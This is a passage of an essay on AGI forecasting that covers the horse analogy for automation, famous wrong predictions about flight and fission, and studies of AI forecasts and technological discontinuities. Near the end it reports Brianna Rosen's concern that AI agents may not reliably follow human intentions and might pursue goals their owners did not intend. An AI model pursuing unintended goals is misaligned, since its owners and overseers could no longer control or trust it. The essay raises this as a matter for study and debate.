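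Even in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, workers end up worse off and stay there if automating tasks becomes permanently easier than inventing new ones for people. AI that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would have roughly this effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo also say that horses had no advantage in new tasks, but for most of the 19th century horses did get new work, including trips to and from railway stations. This ended when one machine could do nearly everything people wanted horses for. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that an economist in 1900 could have cited sixty years of growing horse numbers to dismiss any worry about engines.

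The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *You are not a horse* that the analogy assumes its conclusion. If AI becomes a perfect substitute for human labour, employers will choose whichever is cheaper, but the dispute is over whether it will. This is a strong point against using horses as evidence that AI will replace everyone. However, tractors displaced horses without being perfect substitutes. Farmers still found horses useful for some planting and ploughing in 1956, after most of the horses had gone.

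Another common argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the idea that even someone who is worse at everything should do whatever they are least bad at. Suppose that in a day a tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 100 loads, and a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 2 loads. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul ten loads but the horse could haul only two, so the horse should plough. That frees the tractor to haul ten more loads a day. But if ten loads earn less than the horse's daily feed and stabling cost, the farmer does better without it. Comparative advantage means a worker can always do something useful, but the work may not pay enough to live on.

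Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that people are better placed than horses because they can use new technology and capital to become more productive. Horses also benefited from technology, as a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road. But unlike horses, which could not learn to operate tractors, people can learn to direct AI. Whether this protects wages depends on whether a person with AI remains more useful than AI alone.

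Brynjolfsson and McAfee list differences between people and horses that would matter even if human labour lost most of its value. People can own capital, so they could live on the profits of the machines that replaced them, much as residents of Alaska each received $1,884 from the state's oil fund in 2014. People can also vote for such payments, or for limits on automation, and can revolt if governments ignore them. Leontief had made the same point as a joke, suggesting that if horses could have voted, Congress would have found money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. These differences affect people's income and power, not whether they will have jobs. The protection is also uneven, because the poorer half of the population owns almost no capital, and most countries have not passed the laws it depends on.

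Chess offers a more hopeful precedent. Programs have been far stronger than any person for well over a decade, yet people still play, watch and pay to see human champions. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider demand for things that people want from other people, such as sport, theatre, teaching and therapy, the strongest reason to think human work will last. But horses also kept the jobs that required a horse, such as racing and riding lessons, and these employ far fewer horses than the 25 million that once worked on farms. Chess likewise supports few professionals. The precedent is encouraging for workers only if people turn out to want a human to do the work in a large part of what they buy, as they do with chess but not with ploughing.

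## What past predictions show: flight, fission and earlier AI forecasts

People on both sides of the AGI debate often quote predictions that turned out wrong. Those who think AGI is near cite experts who dismissed aeroplanes or atomic energy shortly before somebody produced them. Sceptics cite AI researchers of the 1960s who expected machines to match people within a few decades. Together, these examples show that experts can be far too pessimistic or far too optimistic about timing. They don't show which mistake is more common, which some researchers have tried to find out by counting.

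### The Wright brothers

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a new glider at Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina. It broke the distance record for gliding by flying 389 feet, but its wings produced much less lift than the brothers had calculated. Wilbur went home discouraged and made a prediction that writers on AI now often quote.

Accounts of Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction about human flight differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reprints Wilbur's account, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but that "it would not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he recalled having said fifty years. Orville remembered him saying a thousand. The first two versions are roughly consistent, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901, and the third is probably an exaggeration. The brothers made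 their first powered flight on 17 December 1903, so even fifty years was more than twenty times too long.

The brothers were close to giving up, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, when the engineer Octave Chanute invited them to address a society of engineers. Preparing the speech made Wilbur go back over their results. They then built a small wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings at dozens of angles. Engineers of the time calculated lift with a formula like this:

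lift = k × wing area × (airspeed)² × a number for the wing's shape and angle

Engineers had used a value of 0.005 for k in the lift equation for almost 150 years. By mid-December, about four months after Wilbur's prediction, the Wrights had found that the true value was about 0.0033, so a wing gave only about two-thirds of the expected lift. Wilbur probably knew as much about flight as anyone alive, but his forecast mainly reflected how stuck he felt, and he could not have known that one wrong number was causing much of the trouble.

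The New York Times made a far worse forecast in October 1903, 69 days before the first flight. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes the editorial, whose writer reasoned that if nature needed a thousand years to prepare a bird with rudimentary wings for easy flight, and ten thousand for a bird with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. This argument from historical analogy failed because evolution was slow for reasons that did not apply to engineers. Evolution has no aim and must wait for each generation to breed, whereas the Wrights tested 38 wings in a few weeks.

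### Atomic energy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, cites the Wrights and two physicists in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes him as talking about fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford knew only how to split atoms by firing particles at them, which used far more energy than it released, and he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method.

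Yudkowsky also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. A single miss does not show that Fermi judged the evidence badly, because someone who is 90% confident expects to be wrong one time in ten. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years away, but admits that he has lost the citation.

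### Why there may be no clear warning

Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" takes its title from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it. He thinks nothing will do this for AGI, because every sign that it is close will be open to dispute.

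He gives several reasons:

- Experts judge the distance to a breakthrough by how hard the work feels, and it can feel just as hard two years before as fifty years before.
- The best-informed project determines when the breakthrough comes, and most experts don't know what that project knows.
- Tools improve quickly. He reckoned in 2017 that a graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field of neural networks had been able to do five years earlier.
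- The first impressive things machines do tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that AI had improved, but also that chess was easier for machines than people had thought.

At a conference where several well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within months one had reached as much as 70%. The prediction was still correct when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but it no longer looked safe.

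Yudkowsky says in the essay that forecasts of when a breakthrough will come are rarely reliable more than a year or two ahead. If he is right, a confident forecast of AGI in 2029 deserves as much suspicion as one for 2100, so the essay is not evidence that AGI is near, although people sometimes cite it that way.

A reader of the essay illustrated the point with a twenty-sided die. Suppose you roll it until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more on average. Similarly, somebody who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year will honestly say "about twenty years" every year until it arrives, and the last of those forecasts will be badly wrong.

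Nearly a decade later, the evidence is still disputed, as Yudkowsky predicted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the release of OpenAI's Astra did not settle whether AGI had arrived or was close. But he also thought people would never be able to call AGI imminent without worrying that they looked foolish. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies routinely called it imminent, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Unless AGI has already arrived, his second prediction was too pessimistic.

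### Early AI forecasts and the climb to the Moon

AI researchers have also been much too optimistic. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, expected a significant advance from one summer's work. People often quote Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, as predicting in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably exist before 2000.

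The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, usually gets credit for the remark that climbing a tree is not progress toward the Moon. His point was that a method that does well on easy problems may have no chance on hard ones. This was true of many programs of the 1960s, which could solve small puzzles but failed at anything like the complexity of ordinary life.

Anyone who applies the remark to AI today needs to show that current methods have a limit, as a tree has a top. The history of getting objects off the ground is less discouraging. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists six occasions since 1783 when the record height jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress.

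| Year | Height | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 | 4 km | Balloon |
| 1803 | 7 km | Balloon |
| 1918 | 42 km | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon |
| 1942 | 85 km | V-2 rocket |
| 1944 | 175 km | V-2 rocket |
| 1957 | 864,000 km | Pellets fired into space, after one day |

No balloon could have reached the Moon, about 384,000 km away, just as Dreyfus's remark implies. But people kept going higher because engineers replaced each method with a new one. AI scores have also kept rising as methods changed, for example when companies introduced reasoning models. That record makes another new method more likely when the present one reaches its limit, but it doesn't show when one would arrive.

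### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey.

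Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about AI forecasts. They found little support for the belief that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Among 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the belief that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

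That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that marked predictions relying on an expert's unexplained judgement, taking it as a record of which forecasters were experts. Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures by type of forecaster.

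| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who work specifically on AGI give the earliest dates, but this doesn't show that they know more, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to choose that career. The same caution applies to forecasts by the staff of AI companies today.

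The remaining finding is that forecasters often chose dates one to two decades ahead. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also reports that, apart from the very oldest, early predictions were spread over time in much the same way as later ones, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning from events. A more charitable explanation is that they assumed a constant chance of AGI each year, such as 5%, which would put the expected date the same number of years ahead every time. However, at 5% a year, the probability of sixty years without AGI is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A forecaster who had assumed that annual chance since 1965 should by 2025 have suspected that it had been too high for most of the period. The chance may be much higher now, but the evidence for that has to come from recent progress.

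Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgement by making similar decisions repeatedly and soon learning whether they were right. Nobody has had that experience with predicting AGI. They distinguish *grind*, which is progress through steady work and money, from *insight*, which depends on ideas nobody has yet had. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take. As an example of an insight whose date nobody could predict, they gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician produced fourteen years later. If AI can turn more computing power into such ideas, some insight will become more like grind and easier to predict.

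A sequel by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism. Armstrong lists its main lessons in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*: experts are overconfident, explicit models are better than personal judgement, and every kind of AI prediction needs more uncertainty.

### Forecasts since 2020

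Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2047 yet, but forecasts of narrower abilities can be checked sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests. Their median forecast for a set of competition mathematics problems was about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best model scored about 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well models resist deliberately misleading images.

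Other forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which did not happen. The AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026.

In these few cases, the largest recent surprises were of fast progress on tasks that a computer can grade. That is a reason to widen forecasts toward earlier dates, at least for such tasks. It is a weaker reason to expect equally frequent surprises in running a department or caring for patients, which have no such clear tests.

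### Which predictions people remember

Famous wrong predictions are a poor sample of all predictions, because people repeat a forecast when its failure makes a good story. Yudkowsky notes that many people also correctly said powered flight was decades away, but nobody quotes them.

The early AI forecasts suffer from the same selection effect. In the 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as made the well-known pre-1980 forecasts that have since failed, yet Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count his whole survey as a single prediction. Simon's forecast was therefore not typical of the field, and the claim that "AI researchers have always said twenty years" is unfair to most of them.

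People also remember successful inventions more readily than failed ones. Chen's newsletter essay *AI is Going to Change Everything (Even if You Lose Money)* describes some that fell short of expectations. Supersonic airliners were supposed to make long-distance travel much faster for everyone, but they lost money. Steve Jobs reportedly thought the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, would matter as much as the personal computer. Enthusiasts expected blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, to transform finance and government, but it has mostly produced financial speculation.

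Chen says that reasoning about AI should begin from this "base rate of failed predictions", but a few failures don't establish a base rate, and neither do a few successes. To calculate one, someone would have to list every technology that looked promising at some date, without knowing how any of them turned out, and count how many met expectations. The comparison with the Segway may also no longer fit in terms of adoption, because the Segway never had many users and AI already has more than a billion. The remaining doubt is about how much difference AI will make and how soon.

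### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts tried to estimate a related base rate: how often technology leaps far ahead of its previous trend. For measures such as the length of the longest bridge, it calculated the usual rate of progress and how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, was rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

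They examined 38 trends.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years of progress | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years of progress | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly outside the past trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all fourteen jumps in the last row, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had such a jump about once in a thousand years. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally. Many of the jumps outside the last row may be artifacts of poor historical data.

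Flight and fission, the two favourite examples of people who think AGI is near, progressed quite differently. A thousand years of work on explosives raised the energy released per unit of weight from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons then raised it to about 4,500 times. Aircraft speeds rose from 1903 until 1956 without any jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Pessimistic experts failed to foresee when flight would arrive, but aircraft then improved at a fairly steady pace.

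Steady improvement can still produce a sudden effect. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes got faster for years but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Long-range missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile must travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean, so rockets were bound to beat the aeroplane's record by a wide margin once they could make the trip. Grace thinks people who followed both trends could have predicted this, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that useful forecasts rarely reach beyond two years.

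Some of the largest technological jumps mattered little. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, although it later laid the second successful Atlantic cable. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918 but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A sudden AI gain on one measure may likewise result from spending a great deal of money in an unusual way, and may matter just as little.

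The *Great Eastern* is also relevant to forecasts that growth will become infinite. The largest Royal Navy ships had been growing along a hyperbolic curve, the same kind that von Foerster fitted to world population, and the curve reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

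The survey gives some support to forecasting AGI by extending trends, because clear breaks are rare even among trends chosen for being dramatic. It is less helpful for choosing which trend to extend. For example, someone extending the well-documented trend in ocean liner speeds would not have predicted how much faster an aircraft would cross the Atlantic in 1919, on the first nonstop flight.

### Whether analogies improve forecasts

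Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested analogies directly, though not on technology. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight real conflicts. (J. Scott Armstrong is a marketing professor, not the Armstrong who studied AI predictions.) Experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, while 35 low-confidence forecasts were right 41% of the time. With samples this small, the difference could be chance, but the more confident forecasts were not more accurate.

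In a later experiment, Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to use history more systematically:

1. List past situations that resemble the one in question.
2. Rate how similar each one is.
3. Match the outcome of each to one of the possible outcomes of the present case.
4. Let somebody else turn the answers into a forecast.

Experts forecasting conflicts without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts made by this method were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had personal experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help. The best group may have been better forecasters even without the method, since people with more experience of similar conflicts presumably knew more about the new one.

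A forecaster could apply the same method to the time between a technology's arrival and its main effect on productivity. That took roughly 100 years for steam, 40 for electric motors in factories and 25 for computers. Suppose that the forecaster rates their similarity to AI at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. The weighted average is:

(2 × 100 + 5 × 40 + 8 × 25) ÷ (2 + 5 + 8) = 40 years

Without steam, the answer falls to about 31 years, and with computers alone it falls to 25. The arithmetic is simple, but to do it the forecaster has to state ratings that others can dispute. Someone who cites one analogy in a speech effectively rates every other case at zero.

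The experiments give only modest support for using analogies in the AGI debate. Conflicts have a few possible outcomes and many similar precedents, whereas general AI has no close precedent, and no living expert has personal experience of the spread of farming or steam. The method also works only if people choose their cases fairly. Green and Armstrong later used it on what they called the "global warming alarm movement", asking experts with different views to nominate similar cases. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed" (*An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013)). Calling the subject an "alarm" steers people toward choosing false alarms as analogies, just as calling AI a "revolution" steers them toward steam.

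In *AI* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson collected 59 categories to which human-level AI might belong, and had five language models score each one on how well AI fits it and how much people know about it. He argues that people reach very different conclusions about AI largely because they start from different categories. The scores are weak evidence, because the models learned such judgements from the same writers who disagree.

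Armstrong and Sotala suggest another way to test both historical patterns and single comparisons, which is to ask whether they would have held if history had gone slightly differently in some way they ignore. The long improvement of computer chips passes, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's own sequence of growth modes does worse, because if the Industrial Revolution depended partly on luck, it might have come centuries later, and the intervals from which he forecast the next mode would have been different.

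### Comparisons that make AI look too familiar

A grand historical comparison can make AI look more important than the evidence warrants, but it can also make AI look more manageable. In October 2026 Brianna Rosen, who directs the Oxford Programme for Cyber Technology Policy, told journalists that earlier technological revolutions are poor guides to AI because it differs from them in speed, scale and other ways. The Cybernews reporter who covered the talk concluded in *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* that comparisons with the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet give people "a false sense of security", as though they already knew how to deal with AI.

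Rosen's main evidence concerns control. She said that leading experts disagree about whether anyone can make AI agents reliably follow human intentions, and that governments cannot see much of what AI companies are building. Her warning about speed is open to dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. But her worry about control applies even if AI spreads slowly, because an AI agent, unlike a steam engine, might pursue a goal its owner did not intend.

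Earlier revolutions also seem reassuring because later, far richer generations wrote their histories, though many early farmers and Manchester's hand-loom weavers did badly. Humanity survived every transition on the usual lists, but people can only look back on transitions that humanity survived, so past survival is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to computing for its continuity with what came before. The nuclear case shows how misleading past trends can be. A military planner in 1944 who extrapolated from a thousand years of explosives would have underestimated the next bomb's power per unit of weight by a factor of more than two thousand.
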